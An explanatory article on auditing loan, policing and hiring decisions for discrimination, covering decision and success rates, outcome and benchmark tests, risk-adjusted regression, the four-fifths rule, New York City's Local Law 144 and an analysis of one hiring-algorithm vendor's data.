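# Auditing decision systems for discrimination with group decision rates and success rates

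## What do decision rates and success rates measure, and what is an audit looking for?

Banks decide who gets a loan, employers whom to interview, police officers whom to search, and tax offices which returns to examine. People make some of these decisions, formulas or machine-learning models make others, and often both are involved. Auditors looking for discrimination examine a record of such decisions to check whether the decision maker applied different standards to different groups, usually defined by race or sex.

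Audits of this kind rely largely on two figures for each group. The decision rate is the share of the group that received the decision under audit, such as the share of applicants who got a loan or the share of stopped drivers whom officers searched. The success rate is the share of those decisions that turned out as intended, such as the share of loans that borrowers repaid or the share of searches that found contraband. Researchers call a comparison of decision rates between groups a benchmark test and a comparison of success rates an outcome test. The idea of the outcome test goes back to the economist Gary Becker.

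### A loan in symbols

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, describe a decision with a handful of symbols, and a single loan application is enough to introduce them. $G$ is the applicant's group, say A or B. $D$ is the decision: 1 if the bank lends, 0 if it refuses. $Y$ is the outcome: 1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not. The bank has to choose $D$ before anyone knows $Y$, so it works from $X$, everything it knows about the applicant at that moment, which may include income, savings, credit history and group membership. The success probability is then

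$$R = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X),$$

the chance that an applicant with this file would repay. If $R$ is 0.7, then out of a great many applicants with files like this one, 70% would repay.

$R$ is the true probability given the file, so it depends on the file as well as the person. If the bank obtained a longer credit history, the same applicant would have a different $R$. The bank's own estimate of $R$, such as a credit score, may be inaccurate.

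The threshold $t_g$ is the lowest success probability at which a member of group $g$ gets the loan. The bank sets $D = 1$ when $R \ge t_g$ and $D = 0$ otherwise. A lender that wants its money back has good reason to behave roughly like this, since if a loan to an applicant with $R = 0.6$ is worth making, so is a loan to an otherwise similar applicant with $R = 0.8$. Real loan officers are less consistent, and Gaebler and Goel also consider a looser version in which the probability of approval rises gradually with $R$ instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

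Papers differ in whether a high value of $R$ is good or bad. Many call $R$ "risk" even where a high value is good. Others measure the chance of something bad. For example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets $y = 1$ for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, so a low value of $R$ favours release.

### Counting the two rates

In the same notation, the two rates for group $g$ are

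$$\text{decision rate} = \Pr(D = 1 \mid G = g), \qquad \text{success rate} = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1,\, G = g).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The first expression is the chance that an applicant drawn at random from group $g$ got a loan. The second is the chance that a borrower drawn at random from group $g$ repaid.

An auditor can estimate a group's decision rate and success rate from three counts: how many people applied, how many of them received loans, and how many of those repaid. The decision rate is loans divided by applicants, and the success rate is repaid loans divided by loans. The different denominators cause many later problems. Refused applicants count in the decision rate but not in the success rate, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

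The first count needs a definite pool of people. For police searches, the pool is everyone officers stopped. Stops have no obvious pool, which is one reason Gaebler and Goel examine searches rather than stops in their audit of California police. An auditor of stops would have to choose between an area's residents and the people who are there during the day, and might then want to weight either group by time spent outdoors.

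California's police stop records are an example of usable data. State law requires police agencies to report all their vehicle and pedestrian stops, and California Policy Lab's *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops* uses 4.7 million of them, from 539 agencies in 2023. The reports record whether the officer searched the person and whether the search found anything unlawful, so they supply all three counts. They list the person's race as the officer perceived it, which may differ from how the person would answer.

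### What counts as a double standard

A decision maker applies a double standard when the thresholds for the two groups differ, that is, when $t_A \ne t_B$. Suppose a bank lends to members of group A if their chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but requires at least 0.7 for members of group B. If an applicant from each group has a 0.6 chance of repaying, only the one from A gets the loan. Group B is the disfavoured group, because its members need a better chance of repaying to get the same loan.

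When the decision imposes a burden, the disfavoured group is the one with the *lower* threshold. For a police search, $D = 1$ means that the officer searches, $Y = 1$ means that the search finds contraband, and $R$ is the chance of finding it given what the officer knows beforehand. The threshold is the amount of evidence an officer requires. If officers search drivers from group A at a 20% chance of contraband and drivers from group B at 10%, they will search a driver from B with a 15% chance but not a driver from A with the same chance. The Stanford Open Policing Project's *Findings*, based on nearly 100 million American traffic stops, describes this kind of double standard as searching people on the basis of less evidence. Fraud investigations and tax examinations work the same way. Bail can be treated as a benefit or a burden, since a judge who decides whom to release also decides whom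 to detain, so the auditor has to settle whether $D$ stands for release or detention before comparing thresholds.

The definition does not depend on motive. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies one cut-off to everyone's credit score, where the scores understate one group's chances of repayment. Suppose the formula scores group A accurately but scores every member of group B 0.2 below their true probability of repayment, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. A member of A then needs a true probability of 0.5 to get a loan, while a member of B needs 0.7. Everyone at the bank may be unaware of this difference.

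A double standard is also not necessarily wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank might spread wealth more evenly over time by holding groups to different standards, and some people would defend that. A lender that uses a single threshold may still be unfair in other respects, since the threshold does not address, for example, why members of one group have less savings when they apply. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* cautions that passing any fairness test does not certify that a system is fair, and argues that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient.

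### Prejudice, statistical discrimination and the two legal categories

Economists usually distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, which Becker described in 1957, the decision maker acts as if it had a taste for avoiding certain people and gives up profit to do so. The standard example is an employer who passes over exceptionally qualified minority applicants. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper on detecting bias at LinkedIn, describes this as a difference in thresholds, where the employer demands higher qualifications from the group it dislikes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Becker's concept also included an employer who is merely "ignorant of their true efficiency", although some later economists have reserved the term for intentional acts. Becker's broad sense is close to what an audit of thresholds looks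 for, while discrimination in the narrow sense is one of several possible causes of it.

In statistical discrimination, a theory Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, a decision maker who cannot see everything that matters about a person uses group membership as evidence about the rest. This requires no distaste for the group. A car insurer, for example, might charge men more because men have more accidents. Suppose a lender does this accurately, so that $X$ includes group membership, the resulting $R$ is correct, and the lender applies one threshold to it. The lender has no double standard, even though an applicant may be denied a loan because of their group. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from equal thresholds that the lender ignored group membership. If the lender's beliefs about a group are false, however, the error shifts the effective threshold, just as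 the faulty credit score did.

Outcomes alone are not enough to tell the two kinds apart. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, study disability insurance applications and stress that the researcher has to specify both what the authority is trying to achieve and what it knows about each applicant.

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and intent is the crucial element. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel explain in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that it includes both openly race-based decisions and neutral-looking policies with a racial motive, and that it covers the use of race as a proxy as well as hostility. Accurate statistical discrimination can therefore be disparate treatment in law while leaving no gap between thresholds for an audit to find.

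Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces an unjustified disparity, regardless of intent. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for certain promotions, Black employees were much less likely to have one, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma did not indicate better job performance. Grossman and colleagues contrast this with a software firm that requires its engineers to have a computer science degree. That requirement also disproportionately excludes Black applicants, but the degree teaches skills used in the job. A plaintiff can still successfully challenge a justified rule by showing that an equally effective policy with a smaller disparity was available.

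Disparate impact is illegal only where a statute prohibits it, chiefly in employment, housing and credit, and its status in credit is now disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026 (the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October to reverse the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

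### Why auditors often have only group totals

An auditor who knew $R$ for every applicant could complete the audit by finding the lowest value at which each group got loans, but hardly anyone has that information. *Testing discrimination in practice* observes that outside researchers can see few of the steps in a real decision system. Hiring alone involves sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Even the organisation that makes the decisions has trouble studying its own system.

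Individual records, where they exist, often lack fields that an audit needs. California's police record many details of a stop only when they conduct a search, so auditors have little information for estimating the chance that someone who wasn't searched had contraband. Administrative files also tend to omit who made the decision, which rules out methods that compare one officer or judge with another. Some American states don't collect or don't release the demographics of drivers stopped by police, so even the totals for each group are missing.

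Totals by group require much less record-keeping, and administrative databases often hold them already, which Gaebler and Goel count as a strength of working from the two rates. However, the rates don't show the full distribution of success probabilities. The auditor has only a decision rate and a success rate for each group, and wants to know the two groups' thresholds, which nobody recorded.

### An example lender

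A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Each applicant has a repayment probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Group A has more people at the top of this range, and group B has more at the bottom. The lender uses a single threshold of 0.5 for everybody, so it refuses the applicants at 0.3 and lends to the rest.

| Repayment probability | A: applicants | A: loans | A: repaid | B: applicants | B: loans | B: repaid |
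|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0 | – | 400 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 400 | 360 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 670 | 1,000 | 600 | 380 |

Each number of repaid loans is an expected value, the number of loans times the probability of repayment. For example, the 300 borrowers from A who each repay with probability 0.7 are expected to repay 210 loans. If borrowers repay independently, chance would typically move each total by about a dozen loans, which is too little to affect the comparison.

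For group A, the decision rate is 900/1,000 = 90%, and the success rate is (100 + 210 + 360)/900 = 670/900 = 74.4%. For group B, the decision rate is 600/1,000 = 60%, and the success rate is (150 + 140 + 90)/600 = 380/600 = 63.3%.

The lender in the table applied the same threshold, 0.5, to everyone, but the auditor sees only the bottom row, where the two rates suggest opposite conclusions. The lender rejected 40% of group B and only 10% of group A, which suggests a higher threshold for B. But borrowers from A repaid more often, by 11 percentage points, and by Becker's reasoning the group whose loans do better is the one that faced the higher threshold, which would be A.

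## What does a gap in decision rates show?

The example lender approves 90% of applicants from group A and 60% of those from group B. The simplest benchmark test compares these two rates. To infer a double standard from the gap, the auditor has to assume that the groups are alike in every factor that legitimately bears on the decision, such as income and payment history. Then a single threshold would produce equal decision rates, and a 30-point gap would mean that the lender had used different thresholds for the two groups. But if A's applicants are more likely to repay, a gap appears under a single threshold as well.

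A small gap can be just as misleading. If the lender raised the threshold for A to 0.7 and left B's at 0.5, it would lend to 700 applicants from A and 600 from B. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 10, even though the lender had introduced a double standard against A.

The raw comparison still matters in law. Grossman and colleagues explain that in a disparate impact case, once a plaintiff shows a substantial gap in selection rates, the burden shifts to the defendant to justify the policy. In employment cases, courts often judge the size of the gap by the four-fifths rule, which *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes as a crude test that often flags too much or too little.

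### Adjusting for other factors

Researchers usually try to make the groups comparable by adjusting for other factors in a regression. For yes-or-no decisions the standard tool is logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance of getting the decision divided by the chance of not getting it:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(D=1)}{\Pr(D=0)} = \alpha_G + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k.$$

The variables $X_1$ to $X_k$ are recorded factors such as income, and each $\beta$ measures how strongly decisions vary with its factor. The term $\alpha_G$ takes one value for each group. If $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ differ, members of one group are more likely to get the decision than members of the other group with the same recorded factors. With no factors in the equation, the odds of a loan from the example lender are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for group A and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for group B, so A's odds are six times B's.

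Some auditors instead define a qualified pool. They might compare the minority share of borrowers with the minority share of applicants above a certain credit rating. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that deciding who counts as qualified is like deciding what to adjust for.

An auditor who adjusts the decision rates no longer has to assume that the groups are alike, but must assume that the adjustment accounts for every factor that legitimately bears on the decision and no others.

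Leaving out a legitimate factor causes omitted-variable bias. In the example, an auditor who knew everyone's repayment probability would find no gap between A's and B's applicants with the same probability. The whole 30-point gap exists because 400 of B's applicants are below the threshold, compared with 100 of A's.

Now suppose the auditor's file lists income but not payment history. Low-income applicants have a repayment probability of 0.3 if their payment history is poor and 0.5 if it is good. For high-income applicants, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9. The lender approves all the high-income applicants. Among low-income applicants, it approves 200 of 300 from A (67%) and 300 of 700 from B (43%). The auditor therefore sees a 24-point gap between applicants with equal incomes. This gap is entirely due to differences in payment history. A linear regression on group and income would average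 it with the zero gap among high-income applicants and give an estimate of about 12 points, even though the lender applies the same standard to both groups.

Jung and colleagues call omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception". Auditors can rarely measure everything a decision maker considered, and most of what they miss is probably at least weakly correlated with group membership.

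### Adjusting for too much

The obvious remedy of adjusting for everything on file, which researchers call a kitchen-sink regression, can err in the opposite direction. In a hypothetical city, police stop 1,000 drivers in each of two neighbourhoods. In the north, 800 are from group A and 200 from group B, and in the south the numbers are reversed. In each group in each neighbourhood, half the drivers have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, 30% have a 15% chance and 20% have a 25% chance. Officers in the north search drivers whose chance is at least 20%, while officers in the south search those whose chance is at least 10%. Within each neighbourhood, officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

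Officers therefore search 20% of drivers in the north and 50% in the south. Across the city, they search 26% of A's drivers and 44% of B's. An auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood will find no gap, because within each neighbourhood the two groups have the same search rate. But the two groups are equally likely to carry contraband, and the whole 18-point gap comes from the lower threshold for searching in the south, where most of B's drivers are. Among drivers with a 15% chance of carrying contraband, officers search 80% of those from B and 20% of those from A.

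The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this error included-variable bias. In his example, *Griggs*, a regression that adjusted for education would have reduced the racial gap, but the lawsuit was about the effect of the diploma requirement itself. Jung and colleagues give redlining as another case. American lenders once denied mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, and an analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would have found no discrimination, even though the lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

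Deciding which factors to leave out of the regression is often hard. A postcode may be a proxy for race, but it may also help predict the outcome, in which case dropping it brings back omitted-variable bias. Ayres proposed keeping such factors in the regression but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues note that an analyst would struggle to determine and defend that level.

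### Comparing people with the same success probability

Jung and colleagues replace the list of factors with a single factor, the probability of success. In their method, risk-adjusted regression, the analyst first builds a statistical model that predicts success from everything on file, using only the people who received the decision, since outcomes are recorded only for them. The analyst then applies the model to everyone, including people who did not receive the decision, to estimate each person's success probability, $\hat{R}$.

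The analyst then runs a regression of the decisions on group and $\hat{R}$ alone:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(D=1)}{\Pr(D=0)} = \alpha_G + f(\hat{R}).$$

Here the curve $f$ describes how decisions vary with the estimated probability. The difference between $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ now compares members of the two groups who have the same estimated chance of success. Finally, the analyst calculates how much this difference could change if the estimates are wrong.

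This method counts a factor only to the extent that it predicts success, so the data determine the limit that Ayres wanted analysts to justify. In the city with two neighbourhoods, the analyst would group drivers by their chance of carrying contraband, regardless of where officers had stopped them, and would see the 80% and 20% search rates among drivers with a middle-level chance.

Jung and colleagues use race and sex to estimate the probabilities, for accuracy. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, for example, so a model that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk and distort the comparison. Grossman and colleagues caution that a model that includes race can mask statistical discrimination. In their study of California police searches, they estimated the probabilities with and without race and gender and got similar results.

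### Frisks in New York

The main application in Jung and colleagues covers 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. It examines frisks, in which an officer pats down a person's outer clothing to check for weapons. Officers recorded whether they found a weapon. For every stop, they also filled in a standard form with the time and place, the suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and reasons such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements".

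Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers estimated each person's chance of having a weapon with a model built on frisks from 2008 and 2009, then compared frisk decisions in the 1.2 million stops of the next two years. The table gives the approximate odds of a frisk relative to those for white pedestrians.

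| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All factors recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated chance of a weapon, and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The kitchen-sink regression in the second row removes most of the raw disparity, even though it leaves out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race. It adjusts for factors such as furtive movements, which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Comparing people with the same estimated chance of having a weapon gives a larger disparity than the raw one, because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. Their average estimated chance was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. Officers guided only by the chance of a weapon would have frisked white pedestrians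 more often than the others.

The last row adjusts for precinct and type of place, such as public housing or transit, in case police have good reason to use a lower bar in some places, perhaps because frisks deter more crime there. This adjustment could partly hide a real disparity, as in the city with two neighbourhoods, so the 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians may be too low.

Each figure in the table is also an average over people with very different chances of carrying a weapon. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians at every level of estimated risk. But they frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians at low risk and less often at high risk, so no single number can describe the comparison between those two groups. Officers also responded only weakly to risk, frisking more than 40% of even the people least likely to be armed, so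 a sharp threshold describes their decisions poorly.

### What the method needs, and what can go wrong

Risk-adjusted regression requires more than group totals: the analyst needs a record for each person with, as far as possible, everything the decision maker saw. Grossman and colleagues add that there must be a measurable sign of a good decision, which exists for a search or a bail release but is hard to define for college admissions. The decision must also be common enough to supply cases for the model. When they applied the method to about 1.5 million California stops from 2022, they excluded seven large police agencies where they couldn't estimate risk accurately. In most of the ten largest agencies they analysed, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with similar estimated risk.

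The method also assumes that the analyst's model, built on people who received the decision, is accurate for people who did not. This assumption fails if the decision maker acted on something that predicts success but is missing from the records, such as a pedestrian's answers to an officer's questions. If officers frisk people who give suspicious answers, those they frisk are more likely to be armed than others who look the same in the records, so the model overestimates the risk that the people they let go were armed.

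The example lender shows how this can create a false finding. Suppose again that the auditor has data on income but not payment history. Every low-income applicant who got a loan had a repayment probability of 0.5, so the auditor's model assigns 0.5 to all low-income applicants, including those whom the lender refused because their true probability was 0.3. Among applicants with an estimated probability of 0.5, the approval rates are then 67% for A and 43% for B. This is the same spurious 24-point gap as before, and it remains because the estimate also leaves out payment history.

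Jung and colleagues tested whether something similar could explain their results. They assumed that an unrecorded yes-or-no factor could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that it might be common in one group and rare in another. Under every version of this assumption, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians with the same chance of having a weapon. The researchers chose the limit of three by deleting 20 important items from simulated records for which they knew the right answer, and the range of estimates still included that answer.

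Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a more recent version of this check in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. It measures how large the average error in the estimated probabilities would have to be to overturn the result. They divided New York's precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped. In the set with the fewest white people, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could have been enough to reverse the direction of the disparity. That would be a large error relative to the share of people stopped who had a weapon, which they estimated at only about 1.7%. The citywide result was more robust.

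### When an algorithm does not use group membership

An auditor of an algorithm may be able to obtain every input, which removes the problem of missing factors. But if the algorithm does not use group membership, a regression of its decisions on group and all the inputs has to give a zero effect of group, so a zero effect is not evidence of fairness.

To see why, write $Z$ for the full set of inputs. Two people with the same $Z$ get the same decision, or the same chance of it if the algorithm includes some randomness. Therefore

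$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Z,\, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Z,\, G=B)$$

for every value of $Z$ that occurs in both groups. A regression that correctly describes how the algorithm uses its inputs leaves nothing for group to explain. This is true whether the inputs predict success well, badly or not at all, and the auditor could have worked it out from the list of inputs without looking at any decisions.

Jung and colleagues illustrate the point with a simplified version of *Griggs*. An employee's experience is a number $E$, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both Black and white employees. The company promotes employees who have a diploma with probability $E$ and never promotes those without one. 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas. Adjusting for both experience and diploma gives a racial gap of zero. At a given level of experience, the chance of promotion is $0.3E$ for a Black employee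 and $0.7E$ for a white one. Since $E$ averages one half, adjusting for experience alone gives a mean gap of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, or 20 percentage points. If the diploma has no bearing on performance, this whole gap is unjustified.

The same thing happens with realistic data. In a simulation based on the New York records, Jung and colleagues generated frisk decisions from everything on the form except race. After adjusting for all those factors, they found similar frisk rates for the three groups, as expected. Yet among pedestrians equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. The simulated decisions depended partly on factors that were correlated with race but had little to do with weapons.

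A zero effect of group therefore shows little more than that the algorithm does not use group membership directly. The effect can also be zero when the algorithm uses irrelevant inputs, when its scores underestimate one group's chances, or when its inputs were deliberately chosen to keep a group out. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to limit loans to minority applicants, so it bases its risk estimates only on neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. The bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in relatively high-risk areas. An auditor who adjusted for neighbourhood, the bank's only input, would find no effect of race.

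## Does passing the four-fifths rule clear a hiring algorithm?

If a hiring algorithm does not use race or sex, a regression that controls for all its inputs cannot show an effect of either. Auditors therefore often go back to comparing raw decision rates. The conventional standard for this comparison in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

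### The impact ratio and the z-test

Selection rate is the usual name for the decision rate in hiring. If $s_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$ and $s_{\max}$ is the highest selection rate of any group, the impact ratio of group $g$ is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}.$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which is below the cut-off of 0.8. But the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. An employer who interviews three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, and interviewing one more woman and one fewer man would have reversed the gap.

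Auditors therefore also check whether chance could explain the difference, usually with a two-sample z-test:

$$z = \frac{s_{\max} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\dfrac{1}{n_{\max}} + \dfrac{1}{n_g}\right)}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{n_{\max}\, s_{\max} + n_g\, s_g}{n_{\max} + n_g}.$$

Here $n_{\max}$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for the two groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the employer were equally likely to select members of either group. A gap at least 1.96 times that size, in either direction, would occur by chance about 5% of the time. In the examples above, $z$ is 2.15 for the employer with 200 applicants and 0.63 for the one with ten.

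In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) follow the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and $z$ is at least 1.96. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the 0.8 threshold sets a minimum size.

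### The example lender passes and fails for the wrong reasons

The guidelines concern employment, but the arithmetic also works for loans. The table shows what would happen if the example lender, with the same 1,000 applicants from each group, set its threshold at different levels. In the last row, the lender uses a different threshold for each group.

| Threshold | A: approved | B: approved | Impact ratio for B | Four-fifths rule |
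|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | pass |
| 0.5 for everyone | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | fail |
| 0.7 for everyone | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | fail |
| 0.9 for everyone | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | fail |
| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | pass |

At its actual threshold of 0.5, the lender fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance ($z = 15.5$). The lender applies the same threshold to both groups, but B has more applicants below it. The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the lender is. With the same applicants and a single threshold for both groups, changing that threshold can move the ratio anywhere from 1.00 to 0.25.

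In the last row, the lender has a double standard against group A but passes the four-fifths rule because the ratio is above 0.8, even though the gap is still statistically significant ($z = 4.7$). The rule also tests for harm to the wrong group. Group A has the highest approval rate despite facing the higher threshold, so its own impact ratio is 1.00 by definition. The rule can never flag the group with the highest selection rate, however strictly the decision maker treats it.

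A lender that failed with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone could therefore pass by adopting a double standard. The result can also depend on whether the test compares approvals or refusals. In the last row, the lender's approval rates meet a four-fifths standard, but its refusal rates, 30% for A and 40% for B, would not, because the lower rate is 75% of the higher one.

### What New York City makes employers publish

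The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires impact ratios for some hiring software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first such law in the nation. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

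The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It also gives the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It doesn't have to include how well the selected candidates did in the job, so a reader can use it for a benchmark test but not for an outcome test.

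New York City's rules take their method of calculation from the federal guidelines but do not include the 0.8 cut-off or any other pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not specified a test of statistical significance either. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the law does not require employers to take any particular action after a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

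The rules include a worked example of a résumé-screening tool, with results for 14 combinations of sex and race. Only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789, but the tool assessed just 17 of them and selected seven. Their $z$ is 0.9, well within the range of chance. Black men have a ratio of 0.806, based on 226 applicants, and their $z$ is 2.5. Looking only for ratios below 0.8 would flag the result for Native American women, which could easily be chance, and miss the one for Black men, which probably isn't.

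Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide how to use it. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group who score above the median for all applicants. Suppose the example lender scored applicants by their true repayment probability. Half of all 2,000 applicants score 0.5 or less and half score 0.7 or more, so the median lies between those values. The scoring rate is 70% for A and 30% for B, and the impact ratio is 0.43. These figures do not depend on the cut-offs the lender later applies, so an auditor who sees only the scores cannot detect whether it uses a different threshold for each group.

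### Enforcement, and the law in late 2026

The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had checked 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% were sent to the wrong place. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

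Employers also have a good deal of discretion over whether the law covers them, which Bommasani and colleagues say has limited its effect. If a company's website has no bias audit, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.

The law was still in force in late 2026, and the department had become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has more money, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The penalties are modest for a large employer, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one,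 although every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Other states focus more on preventing discrimination than on publishing ratios. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California regulators have clarified that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated decision systems (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). An employer there is responsible for a discriminatory decision even if software largely made it. As of July 2026, California legislators were also advancing bills that would require employers and developers to test these systems. Federal policy is moving the other way, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised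 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

Bias audits in New York can combine data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues examined how this affects impact ratios, using data from pymetrics, a company that builds hiring algorithms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

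Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the job play the games from how random people in its database do. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated scores above 0.5 as recommendations, as the company does when it publishes results. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. With about 2,400 applications per position, employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

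The researchers first pooled all the applications and then examined each position separately. The table shows both sets of results for the four largest racial groups. "Before correction" and "after correction" refer to an adjustment for the large number of tests.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions assessed | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
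|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Every group comfortably passes the four-fifths rule when applications for all positions are pooled. Sara Kassir and colleagues at pymetrics reported the same result in 2023, finding no gap in pooled selection rates that would prompt scrutiny under US law. But when each position is considered separately, 10.62% of the positions assessed had adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions attracted 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of their total. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had adverse impact, and those positions attracted 14.74% of their applications.

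The correction matters because the researchers ran hundreds of tests. If 772 positions had no real gap, a test with a 5% error rate would still find a significant difference in dozens of them. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts by ranking the $m$ tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The procedure finds the highest rank $k$ at which

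$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and treats the tests up to that rank as significant. The aim is that no more than 5% of the significant results, on average, should be false alarms. For Black applicants, this reduced the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82. The researchers add that the uncorrected count may be just as relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate individual employers.

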